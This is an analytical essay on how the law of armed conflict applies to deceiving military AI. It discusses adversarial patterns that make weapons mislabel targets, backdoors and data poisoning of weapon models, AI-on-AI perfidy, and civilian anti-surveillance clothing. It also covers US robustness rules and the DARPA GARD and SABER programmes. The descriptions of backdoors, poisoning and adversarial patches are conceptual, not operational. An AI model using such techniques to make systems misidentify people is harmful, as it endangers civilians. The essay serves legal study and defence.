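| False negative | The weapon does not target the adversary's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | The weapon becomes less accurate in any way | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

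A military false positive, such as making the deployer's weapon mistake the deployer's own tanks for enemy tanks, is an attack because the adversary intends violence. It can be lawful, since the deployer's tanks are legitimate targets for the adversary. But the adversary takes on all the duties of an attacker. It must check that the objects it causes the weapon to mislabel really are military, weigh the likely harm to nearby civilians, and reduce that harm, for instance by triggering the error only when few civilians are around.

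A civilian false positive, such as the turtles, is always unlawful. This is true even if the adversary also destroys some of the deployer's equipment, for example by using a rooftop pattern to make a drone crash into a block of flats.

Kwik argues that an adversary who uses an agnostic false positive can be carrying out an attack even though it is indifferent to what the weapon hits. It is attacking if it can reasonably foresee death, injury or damage, even if it can't tell whether soldiers or civilians will suffer. Using the same false tanks could therefore be an attack in a town but not in an empty field.

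Kwik does not normally count causing a false negative as an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. He allows for a broader reading, under which seriously impairing an enemy's military operations counts as an attack. Which reading is used makes little practical difference, because hiding one's own soldiers usually adds little danger for civilians and the extra duties that apply to attacks would be easy to meet.

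In a random drop, the adversary only wants the weapon to make more errors, perhaps so that the deployer stops trusting it and withdraws it. Smoke has a similar effect on laser-guided bombs. The adversary often can't predict what the weapon will hit, but sometimes it can guess well. If the adversary degrades a gun that protects convoys from ambushes, and the errors occur in towns, it should expect the gun to shoot civilians.

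The technique matters because it affects how much the adversary can foresee. Backdoors are the most likely to count as attacks, since the adversary chooses when and where to trigger the error. Ordinary data poisoning is the least likely. In Kwik's example, an adversary makes a weapon quicker to fire, but the deployer will not use it until the following month and will decide where to use it. The harm is then too uncertain for the adversary to weigh in advance, and the deployer has time to test the weapon.

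The foreseeability test could also cover deception that doesn't involve AI. Kwik justifies the test partly on the ground that even a careful deployer may be unable to detect an adversarial pattern in time, so somebody else has to protect the civilians. A good dummy tank beside a farmhouse may be just as hard to detect, and it may foreseeably draw a missile that kills the farmer. Kwik limits his framework to countermeasures that exploit machine learning, but the definition in Article 49 doesn't depend on the technology. If foreseeable harm is enough, armies might have to assess proportionality before placing ordinary decoys near houses.

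### Control, intent and foresight

Kwik's model was a rule for hackers in the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020), a statement of the law by a group of experts that does not bind states. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, according to the degree and duration of that control. The commentary then deals with hackers who interfere with a weapon without taking it over completely:

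- A hacker who knowingly makes the weapon fire at a target, or a type of target, of his own choosing is responsible for the consequences.
- So is a hacker who intends the weapon to strike civilians or to fire indiscriminately.
- A hacker who only foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate has probably broken the duties of constant care and protection in Articles 57(1) and 58(c).
- If both sides are fighting for control and the weapon crashes into civilians, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

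Kwik agrees with the manual on deliberate harm but goes further on foreseeable harm. He reads the manual as leaving the attacker's duties with the deployer when the adversary foresaw indiscriminate fire but did not intend it. He would place those duties on the adversary as well. In a crowded town, the manual would require the adversary to take care, while Kwik would require it to estimate the civilian harm and hold back if that harm was excessive.

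William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, gives more weight to intent in deciding who the attacker is. Kwik cites his idea of a "parry", in which a defender turns violence away from its target without choosing a new one and so does not become the attacker. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause harm. He thinks it may be difficult to call mere deflection an attack, and expects many cases in between to be hard to decide. The article is a friendly response to Kwik's new research project, and Boothby had commented on drafts of Kwik's original article.

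The two approaches differ when an adversary deflects a weapon without aiming at anything in particular but knows that it will land in a town. Under Boothby's approach this could still be a parry, because the adversary has not adopted the weapon as its own, while under Kwik's it is an attack, because the harm is foreseeable. Kwik's test protects civilians better in this case, but it is harder to apply for someone who may have seconds to react to an incoming missile.

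Spoofing raises the same problem. If Russia spoofed the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states only to make them miss their targets, that would resemble a parry, but steering one to a chosen fuel depot would be closer to taking control of it. The United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force between states is also relevant, because Latvia is not a party to the war. Boothby raises the similar case of a defender deflecting missiles into a neighbouring country. He asks whether the answer depends on what either side knew, intended or recklessly ignored, but leaves the question open.

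CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, agrees with Kwik that knowledge matters. It rejects the view that an attack requires a motive to harm, because a party could then escape the rules by claiming a better motive. Deliberately redirecting a weapon while knowing its violent effects is enough. The exercise treats it as a new and unlawful attack when a state protects its own civilians by hacking an incoming missile and sending it into an enemy neighbourhood. Van Benthem's *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) also classifies sending a missile back towards the enemy as an attack. The treaty requires a state to take only feasible measures to protect its own people, so on her reading this duty need not conflict with the duty to spare the enemy's civilians.

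### Civilians on the adversary's own side

Article 49 covers only violence "against the adversary", which creates a gap that Kwik's table does not show. In another case from CCDCOE, a state redirects an incoming enemy missile towards one of its own neighbourhoods, killing people there, so that it can accuse the enemy of a war crime. According to the exercise, this was not an attack in the legal sense, because the victims were under the state's own control, but the state violated their right to life under human rights law.

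Beta's motive for handing out the turtles was much the same, but Alpha controlled the town. Article 49(2) applies the rules on attacks even in a country's own territory when the enemy controls it, so handing out the turtles counts as an attack even if the villagers are citizens of Beta. If Beta had handed out the same turtles in a town it still controlled, to draw fire from Alpha's drones, CCDCOE's reading would imply that this was not an attack, while Kwik's table would classify it as one.

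This could matter often, since defenders use many countermeasures on their own territory. In Kwik's historical example of an agnostic false positive, Britain, presumably to protect military targets, fed Germany false intelligence during the Second World War that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods in England. On CCDCOE's reading, a similar deception today would not be a British attack, so the proportionality rule for attackers would not apply to Britain. It would still have to protect its own people under Article 58 and human rights law.

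### Soldiers whom a weapon labels as Red Cross staff

A pattern that only keeps a detector from finding soldiers is camouflage, and therefore a lawful ruse. It would count as an attack only under a very broad definition of violence. States disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables a system without damaging it is an attack. According to CCDCOE, Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and several others can also count a loss of function. A weapon that fails to detect one uniform still works against everything else, so the pattern might not be an attack even under the broader view.

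Suppose the pattern makes an unmanned tank's software label the soldiers as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up to it and destroy it. Article 37 forbids this apparent perfidy only if it leads to death, injury or capture. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that the rule does not cover the treacherous destruction of a building or a car. By the same logic, it would not cover the destruction of a tank with nobody inside. The soldiers would break the rule only if they used the deception to kill, injure or capture people.

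The ban on misusing emblems is broader because it applies even if nobody is hurt. But Henderson and colleagues describe it as a ban on using a false emblem or flag, and an adversarial pattern may contain no red cross, only a print that looks meaningless to a person. A vehicle that falsely transmits a recognised medical identification signal is a clearer case of misuse, because Article 38 also covers protective signals.

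It is also unclear whether a machine can be a victim of perfidy, because Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" that he must grant protection. Kwik (2024) preferred the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, since a machine just executes its programming. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, similarly argued that belief and confidence require a conscious mind, so deceiving an autonomous system could rarely, if ever, be perfidy under the current understanding of the law.

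Both have since argued the opposite. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a convoy of robot vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The defenders' software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. They consider this perfidy under existing law. They argue that the rule against perfidy exists to keep protective signals reliable, so it should be enough that a signal caused the machine to grant protection, whether or not the machine believed anything.

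The more reliably a weapon spares anything marked as medical, the easier it is to exploit. Their best argument is that if the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore medical markings, and real ambulances would be in greater danger. This is a good reason to read the treaty broadly, but the treaty still contains the words "to believe". Those words are a greater obstacle in a criminal trial, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to interpret crimes strictly.

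Even on the broader reading, perfidy requires intent, and the wearer may not know what label the weapon assigns. An adversary can't see how the enemy's tank classifies people, so it may learn only that the tank spares soldiers who wear the pattern, which would also happen if the label were "tree". Kwik suggests that intent is easier to establish if the adversary was trying to produce a protected label than if it would have accepted any label except "soldier". The soldiers and the pattern's designers may also know different things. A computed pattern is optimized for an objective, and design records would show whether the designers were trying to lower the score for "soldier" or raise the score for "Red Cross".

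### A crowd that does not exist

If a weapon holds fire when it counts too many civilians, an adversary could protect an ammunition depot by making the software detect dozens of people on an empty roof. Kwik tentatively concludes that this is not human shielding, because the adversary has put no civilians in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live next to an arms depot. The treaty lists misinformation among lawful ruses.

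The argument about incentives also applies here. A deployer whose weapons keep aborting attacks because of imaginary crowds will be tempted to raise the limit or ignore the count, leaving real crowds unprotected. If the adversary uses the pause to kill enemy soldiers, the three lawyers' broader reading of perfidy might also cover the false crowd, because it triggers a legal duty to hold back. But a commander who uses the false crowd only to save a depot has not killed, injured or captured anyone by doing so.

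### Corrupted advice to a commander

The chain of responsibility is longer when the deceived system advises a person. For example, a planted document might lead the system to recommend a strike on a factory instead of an ammunition depot, and an officer might approve it. In his Lieber Institute article, Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the person to follow the advice and how foreseeable it was that they would.

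Article 57 requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target. If there was time to check, approving a plausible list without opening any of the documents behind it would probably not meet this requirement. The adversary's position is less clear. Planting a forged report is a traditional ruse, but an adversary who chooses a factory full of workers knows who will die if the deception succeeds. Under Kwik's general test, that knowledge would be a strong reason to treat the adversary as an attacker too, provided the adversary could expect the officer to approve the strike.

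Perfidy is easier to establish when a human makes the decision, because a person can certainly believe that a target is protected. But it is harder to call the adversary the attacker, because that person had a chance to discover the deception.

### What the deployer still has to do

Even if the adversary is treated as the attacker, the deployer keeps its own obligations to civilians, because under Article 51(8) one side's violation never releases the other. In the turtle story, both sides may have broken the law. Beta attacked the villagers, but Alpha's guns killed dozens of people carrying harmless ornaments, which suggests that nobody was supervising the guns closely enough to stop them after the first shots.

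These duties begin before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 requires states to review whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Under the Oslo Manual, the reviewer must judge whether the weapon's design and planned use allow the rules to be applied properly, but does not have to predict whether its use will comply on every occasion. Kwik notes that a poisoned model could pass an honest review. He would hold the deployer responsible only for countermeasures that it could foresee and identify. An army that trained its model on unchecked internet data would have a much weaker excuse than one whose careful security was defeated by a skilled enemy.

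How much protection against interference the law requires is less certain. CCDCOE argues that the duty to take feasible precautions may include securing a weapon against hackers, but acknowledges that states have not explicitly accepted this as law. Boothby, as Kwik reports, goes further, arguing that deployers must do everything feasible to keep systems robust against known kinds of interference that would make them indiscriminate. Adversarial patterns have been public knowledge for more than a decade, so a deployer could hardly claim that such attacks in general were unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted a particular pattern.

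Once the weapon is in use, supervisors have to be able to intervene. The Oslo Manual warns that if compliance depends on a person who is watching too many weapons at once, the deployer may not have taken adequate precautions. Decoys can cause this problem by giving each operator more objects to judge. The deployer may then have to field fewer weapons or suspend some, even if every weapon is working as designed.

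An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. That may mean diverting a single missile. If a fleet shares one model, the deployer may have to withdraw every copy until it understands the error, as Alpha did. Alpha could argue that nobody could have foreseen the turtles before the massacre. If it had put the same guns back into service the next day without finding the cause, that defence would have been very weak.

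Records are essential for deciding who was responsible. Kwik observes that the deployer is probably the only party able to examine its weapon and work out which countermeasure affected it, and that the adversary can remove a pattern as soon as it has worked. The deployer could therefore also blame an enemy countermeasure for an ordinary software failure. Kwik accepts that proof will often be missing or secret, and sees his framework mainly as guidance for parties who want to obey the law.

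Several current efforts may produce more detailed guidance. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that adversarial attacks change what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons must involve. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch urges states to develop common good practices for testing, legal reviews and reviews after an operation, and suggests discussing how precautions in attack apply to military AI. Kwik is helping to draft a manual on international law and AI in warfare, a project that runs until 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*. Like the Oslo Manual, the manual would not bind states unless they adopted its rules.

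## Civilians as users of countermeasures

The rules on deceiving weapons mostly concern armed forces, but civilians can also try to deceive AI, for different reasons. A protester may want to hide from surveillance cameras. A farmer near the front may want to avoid an attack by a drone whose software misidentifies his spade as a rifle. Other civilians want to obstruct an armed force, for example by jamming its drones so that their own side's tanks can advance.

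A protester whose patterned coat fails to fool a street camera is usually no worse off than without it, unless she took a risk because she trusted it. A farmer who wears one to evade an autonomous weapon may die if it fails. Civilians who obstruct an army may also lose their legal protection against attack, even if the obstruction succeeds.

### Patterned clothing and make-up

Civilians can use make-up against face recognition much as disruptive paint is used on a truck. In CV Dazzle, an early project, the artist Adam Harvey used asymmetrical make-up and hairstyles to confuse face recognition. *Resisting Surveillance Through Art*, a 2015 essay by the surveillance scholar Torin Monahan in Communication Currents, describes the designs as effective but reports no test. Participants in a 2021 workshop called "Drag Vs AI" painted their faces for the same purpose. In *AI Security*, Siva Kumar and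 Anderson explain that face recognition copes with ordinary amounts of make-up but can fail when it is exaggerated.

Later designs used computed patterns. The best known is a colourful sweater, called an "invisibility cloak" because it can make a detector miss its wearer. Siva Kumar and Anderson write that it works only in controlled settings and is generally ineffective against real surveillance. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on adversarial clothing, hats and eyewear. In six, the designs were tested on one to ten people, often the researchers themselves or their colleagues, and the seventh gave no number. The sweater was physically tested on one wearer.

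Recent results are stronger. In *AdvTiles* (2026), patterned clothing evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothing that evaded detectors combining visible-light and thermal cameras, in various scenes and distances. This result weakens the objection that a thermal camera would find the wearer anyway.

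The tests still involved very few people. The thermal study had five volunteers, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) had two actors, both at least 178 centimetres tall. At 95% confidence, a garment that works on everyone in a random sample of five could fail on up to 45% of wearers, or up to 78% if the sample is only two.

The 2025 study also counted an attack as successful if no box labelled "person" overlapped the wearer closely enough. An attack would therefore count as successful if the detector marked only the wearer's legs, even though a guard could still use that box to find the wearer.

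Outside such tests, the wearer does not know which model the detector uses or where the camera is. A bag or a folded arm can cover part of the pattern, and the T-shirt pictured in Kwik's article for the Lieber Institute hides its wearer from the detector only while the whole pattern is in view. As with patches on vehicles, distance blurs the print, and video gives the detector many chances to find the wearer.

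None of these studies tested clothing or make-up against a weapon, so they provide no evidence that either would protect anyone from one. A pattern that fools only software would not stop a human operator who attacks civilians on purpose. *Killzone* (2025), by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, documents Russia's use of short-range drones against civilians along the lower Dnipro, where many settlements still have between 20% and 50% of their pre-war population. According to Truth Hounds' *Can volunteers use electronic warfare equipment?*, a UN commission found that drone operators in the Kherson region had used live video to attack clearly civilian targets.

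### Adversarial methods as resistance

Some scholars defend adversarial attacks as a form of civil resistance. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object to the habit of treating whoever attacks a model as the wrongdoer. A face recognition system cannot tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber, so making it robust defeats both. They quote DARPA's stated aim of making machine learning "incapable of being deceived" and ask who would be deceiving it.

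The team describes several uses of adversarial attacks it considers desirable. Photographers can alter pictures of a protest before posting them so that software is less likely to identify the people in them. Someone who suspects that a company trained its model on her photograph can use an attack to find out, and perhaps sue. When a lender keeps its model secret, an attack may be one of the few ways to learn whether race affects its decisions. The team also wants companies to refuse to harden systems for governments that use them against protesters.

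*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) makes a broader case for "protective optimization technologies", which people can use against a harmful system when its owner won't cooperate. Their examples include printed eyeglasses and anti-recognition camouflage. Sauvik Das coined the phrase "subversive AI" for adversarial tools that disrupt institutional surveillance. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) supports his call to involve the people under surveillance in designing such tools, because surveillance falls most heavily on already marginalised groups.

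Researchers in the field seldom take this view. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano et al., 2021) examined 91 papers on adversarial machine learning from a leading conference, 88 of which included a statement on social impact. Of these statements, 62 presented robustness as desirable whatever the system's purpose, and 38 presented attackers as bad and defenders as good. Military funders supported 32 of the 91 papers. However, the statements are weak evidence of what researchers believe, because 58 of them mainly repeated the paper's conclusions.

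Monahan criticises anti-surveillance art for treating surveillance as inevitable and leaving each person to escape it alone. Even successful hiding does not challenge the legitimacy of surveillance or its unequal use. He would prefer collective action and more transparent institutions. Defenders of adversarial methods could reply that a protester needs protection today, while reform may take years, but this reply holds only if the tools work.

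Fawkes, a popular data poisoning tool for civilians, probably offers little lasting protection. It alters photographs before people post them, so that a face recognition model trained on the altered pictures fails to recognise the same people later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that a user alters a picture once, but it then has to fool every future model. A company can keep the picture and wait for a better model. Clothing has less of this problem because the wearer can change it, but an agency can still search stored footage again with newer software.

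For *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people who had tried Fawkes and similar filters on their own photographs. Participants doubted that the filter worked when they couldn't see any changes, but they often disliked the look of visible changes.

Resistance can also make surveillance worse. Albert, Penney and colleagues imagine a state that improves its software after protesters put on masks, and again after they turn to adversarial clothing and glasses. Eventually the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk. Everyone is then under more invasive surveillance, including people who never wore a mask. Kulynych and colleagues concede that the side with more knowledge and resources is likely to gain most from such an arms race.

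### The argument for a right to hide from weapons

A defence of civilian countermeasures against mistaken attack needs three premises:

- People may protect themselves from wrongful harm.
- The countermeasure lowers their risk.
- It does not shift the harm to somebody else.

Hardly anyone would deny that people may protect themselves from wrongful harm, but not all harm to civilians in war is unlawful. An attack on an ammunition depot can be lawful even if the attacker expects it to kill someone living nearby. That person has still done nothing to deserve death, and nobody would blame her for running away. The premise is therefore acceptable if "wrongful" means undeserved rather than unlawful. It does not similarly support a fighter who wants to escape a lawful attack.

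It is much less certain that a countermeasure lowers the risk, because looking unusual can attract suspicion. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS, quotes a soldier in the war in Ukraine: "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them." The study notes that a cynic might think the Russian authorities had planted the story. But Ukrainian apps had let ordinary people report enemy movements, so even an object as familiar as a phone could make its owner a suspect.

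Let m be the chance that a weapon mistakes an ordinary civilian for a fighter during an encounter, s the share of those mistakes that a coat prevents, and e the extra chance that its odd appearance leads to an attack. The coat helps only if

m × s > e

In a hypothetical case where the weapon makes this mistake once in 1,000 encounters and the coat prevents half of these mistakes, the coat does more harm than good once e exceeds one in 2,000. When mistakes are rare, even a little extra suspicion can therefore cancel the benefit.

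A false label may be even worse. In Kwik's turtle story, the villagers died because a pattern made the guns' software detect rifles. Someone who buys a patterned coat cannot check which label a weapon will give it. Even a coat that works as intended might be dangerous, because a weapon that holds fire when it detects civilians nearby would not detect a family hidden by their coats.

In that case the coats also endanger the neighbours, because the lower count makes a strike on all of them more likely. Other countermeasures can shift harm more directly. The Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* describes a scenario in which a defender jams a drone aimed at a military headquarters and it hits a civilian object instead.

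Kulynych and colleagues found the same problem in peacetime when they simulated how the town of Leonia, New Jersey, could slow its streets to stop the Waze navigation app from sending motorway traffic through it. Without changes, Waze would send drivers through the town once motorway traffic slowed to below about 31 miles per hour. Slowing selected streets lowered that threshold to 19 miles per hour, but the cars would probably go through somewhere else instead.

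Shifting harm to others is not always wrong. Most people would let someone duck a bullet, even if it might then hit a person behind, but would not let him use that person as a shield. Wearing a coat with an adversarial pattern is closer to ducking. The objection to wearing one is stronger when the wearer knows that others will be harmed in her place.

Soldiers may copy a pattern that protects civilians. The deployer then has a reason to train its weapons to treat the pattern as hostile, which would put civilians who wear it in more danger than before. Keeping the pattern secret would delay this, but few civilians could then use it.

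The argument supports allowing civilians to try such measures, at least where they don't endanger others. It doesn't justify relying on existing patterned clothing, because there is no evidence that such clothing lowers the risk from weapons.

### Taking a direct part in hostilities

Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define this phrase. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* proposes criteria that an act must meet in full:

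- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- Direct causation: the act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is designed to support one party to the conflict at another's expense.

The threshold for military harm is low. Clearing mines or interfering electronically with a military computer network can be enough, even if nobody dies. The requirement of direct causation is stricter. Workers in an ammunition factory do not meet it, because they only build up their side's capacity to fight.

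The table applies these criteria to countermeasures.

| What the civilian does | Direct participation? |
|---|---|
| Wears a pattern only to avoid a mistaken attack | Probably not, since the army loses no lawful target |
| Designs patterns for an army in general | Usually not, since any harm is indirect |
| Fits patterns to army trucks for a particular assault | Probably |
| Jams drones so that an army can advance | Yes |
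| Jams a drone that is hunting evacuees | No, if the purpose is self-defence |

Truth Hounds use the two jamming cases to explain when Ukrainian volunteers may use jammers. They rely on the ICRC's view that people who defend themselves against unlawful violence are not supporting one side against the other. A legal expert in UNITED24 Media's *In Drone Warfare, Can Journalists Shoot Down FPVs?* likewise says that civilians who act in self-defence keep their protection if they don't intend to help a party to the war.

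Truth Hounds add that a volunteer's jammer disrupts both Ukrainian and Russian drones, which they take as further evidence that the volunteer is not helping either side. This argument is weak, because a jammer that helps an army advance may also disrupt both sides' drones.

The self-defence argument is harder to apply when the drone's target is lawful. Suppose a drone is diving at an army truck parked outside a woman's house, and she jams it only to save her home. If the attack is lawful, she is not resisting unlawful violence, and her jammer also saves the truck. She could argue that she did not design the act to help the army, but the drone's operator cannot see her reasons.

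The ICRC limits the loss of protection to the specific hostile act. A civilian who jams drones for the army on Monday and goes shopping on Tuesday is protected again on Tuesday, even if she plans to jam drones again. The ICRC reasons that soldiers cannot reliably tell what a civilian did before or intends to do next. The other side may still prosecute her for Monday's jamming. A civilian who joins an armed group as a regular fighter loses protection for as long as that role lasts.

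The ICRC's criteria are not binding. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) explains that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes a different approach. A civilian therefore can't be sure which test the opposing army will apply.

Military experts interviewed by Truth Hounds advise civilians against using jammers. Jammers are generally not very effective without training, can interfere with Ukrainian operations and may make the user look like a soldier. The experts recommend devices that warn of nearby drones instead.

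### Being recognised

Civilians can also try to make a weapon recognise them correctly. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal emblems do this for medical services and certain humanitarian organisations, but other civilians, such as a farmer carrying a spade, have no right to wear one. The red cross is also easy to fake because it is simple. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, explain that it had to be simple enough to reproduce quickly in wartime.

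An autonomous weapon will spare an ambulance because of its emblem only if the detector is trained to recognise the emblem and the rest of the software holds fire in response. The emblem also has to be visible to the sensor, and red paint that is clear to an ordinary camera may not show up on a thermal one. By the 1970s, the ICRC considered a visual emblem insufficient by itself, and Additional Protocol I added light and radio signals, which some medical ships and aircraft use.

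Fake emblems may be perfidy, and they endanger the people who use real ones. If 100 genuine ambulances and five fakes use a road, 95% of the vehicles with a red cross are still genuine. But soldiers who have lost friends to a fake may stop trusting the emblem.

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would be harder to fake. It would mark computers and data, such as a hospital's servers, so that hackers know the law protects them, but it would not mark people or buildings for a camera. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* identifies the chosen design as the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). According to Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem*, ADEM is meant to provide reliable and tamper-proof identification.

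D'Cunha and Vignati describe two further requirements. No central body should control who uses the emblem, and a military hacker must be able to check for it without alerting the hospital. Otherwise, the hacker would have to reveal an operation to obey the law.

An internet standards group began work on digital emblems in July 2025. Its tasks include specifying how to bind an emblem to the asset it protects. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). States would still have to add the emblem to the law.

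A similar signed signal could in principle identify an ambulance to a drone, though tying it to a particular vehicle would be difficult. A valid signature can prove that a health ministry issued the emblem, but not that the transmitter is still in the right ambulance or that there are no armed soldiers inside. The signal would also reveal the ambulance's position.

Being recognizable as civilians protects people only from an enemy who wants to spare them. In February 2025, volunteers near Pokrovsk were evacuating civilians in a minibus marked "EVACUATION" in red on white. They had left their jammers behind so that nobody would mistake the minibus for a military vehicle. A Russian drone hit it anyway, and the driver lost an arm and a leg.

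## What armed forces ask of robustness research

Armed forces need their autonomous weapons to keep working when someone tries to deceive them, whether an enemy army or a civilian wearing a coat patterned to confuse the weapons' sensors. Armed forces have responded with rules for developers and with research programmes. Most of the public detail comes from the United States, where the main rule is Directive 3000.09 and DARPA has set up two programmes, GARD and SABER.

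### The requirement in Directive 3000.09

The latest public version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to show that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that waits for a person's approval.

| Stage | What the directive requires |
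|---|---|
| Design | AI that is resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Testing | Realistic trials, and proof that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data |
| Senior approval, where needed | An assessment of performance under possible enemy action |
| After fielding | Monitoring for changes that make new tests necessary |

Fast reprogramming shortens a countermeasure's useful life, but developers need time to retest changed software and make sure critical safety features still work. A weapon may also need senior approval again if the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those in the original review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

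The directive sets no minimum standard for robustness. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Testers check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a weapon with undemanding requirements could pass.

The directive is also stricter about some errors than others. It counts any loss of intended function as a failure, including a drone not detecting a painted truck. But the duty to minimise failures means reducing unintended engagements, such as strikes on civilians, to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The directive therefore gives priority to preventing false positives, whereas most published tests of patterns on vehicles concern false negatives.

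The directive covers only weapons, so it probably excludes an assistant that reads captured documents and recommends targets, even if an officer then orders a strike based on its advice.

### New orders and old gaps

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. That date has passed and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to its rules.

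The memorandum defines robustness broadly, as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those "outside intended operating conditions". It directs agencies to prioritise research on robustness, reliability, steerability (the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives) and controllability (the ability to monitor a system and correct it). It provides no money itself, but calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and for a national security test range for AI, if Congress provides the funding.

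Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would weaken existing safeguards. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote that an allied country might close its bases to American forces after a friendly-fire accident or civilian deaths. This would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. In Kwik's terms, the enemy would be inducing a false positive for a diplomatic purpose, and it might need to succeed only once.

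Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that some projects, including AI weapons, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

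The shortage could affect robustness, because the directive's definition of "robust AI" comes from the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. But the guidelines also cover other matters, such as bias and accountability, so a project that departs from them won't necessarily produce a system that is easy to fool.

Congress may put some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee's June 2026 draft would require the Pentagon to update its directive but give the department more discretion than the Senate's draft. Both drafts faced an uncertain path through Congress.

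### GARD and its public tools

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme was meant to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to produce defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA also wanted to test those defences in realistic scenarios, because it thought the usual simple scores might be poor measures of security.

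Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google produced four public resources:

- Armory is a test bed on which researchers can run large, repeatable evaluations of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models. IBM had released a first version in 2018, before GARD began.
- APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches.
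- Google's self-study collection contains "test dummies", simple examples of common approaches to defence.

APRICOT is the most relevant to weapons because it tests physical patches outside the laboratory. It has more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places from different distances and angles and in different light. MITRE's researchers found it very hard to keep patches effective in such conditions, although some still made detectors detect objects that were not there. Later tests on real cars also had mixed results.

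DARPA credits GARD with these tools and training materials, but its public summary reports neither a general theory nor a defence that works against broad categories of attack. Other researchers have not found such a defence since, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested. One cause of these failures is that researchers often test their own defences against weak attacks, a problem that GARD's tools do address.

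### Why DARPA started SABER

DARPA began its SABER program in March 2025 with a call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The program's premise, according to DARPA's *SABER*, is that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers had usually controlled the model's inputs far more closely than an enemy could, so the call for proposals treats their results as an upper bound on what attacks might achieve in war.

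RAND's researchers expressed similar doubts in 2022 but concluded that hiding objects from AI was infeasible in most military cases. DARPA concludes only that the risk is largely unknown. Public evidence supports DARPA's more cautious position. For example, nobody has shown that Russia's tyres or stripes protected anything from an AI-guided weapon.

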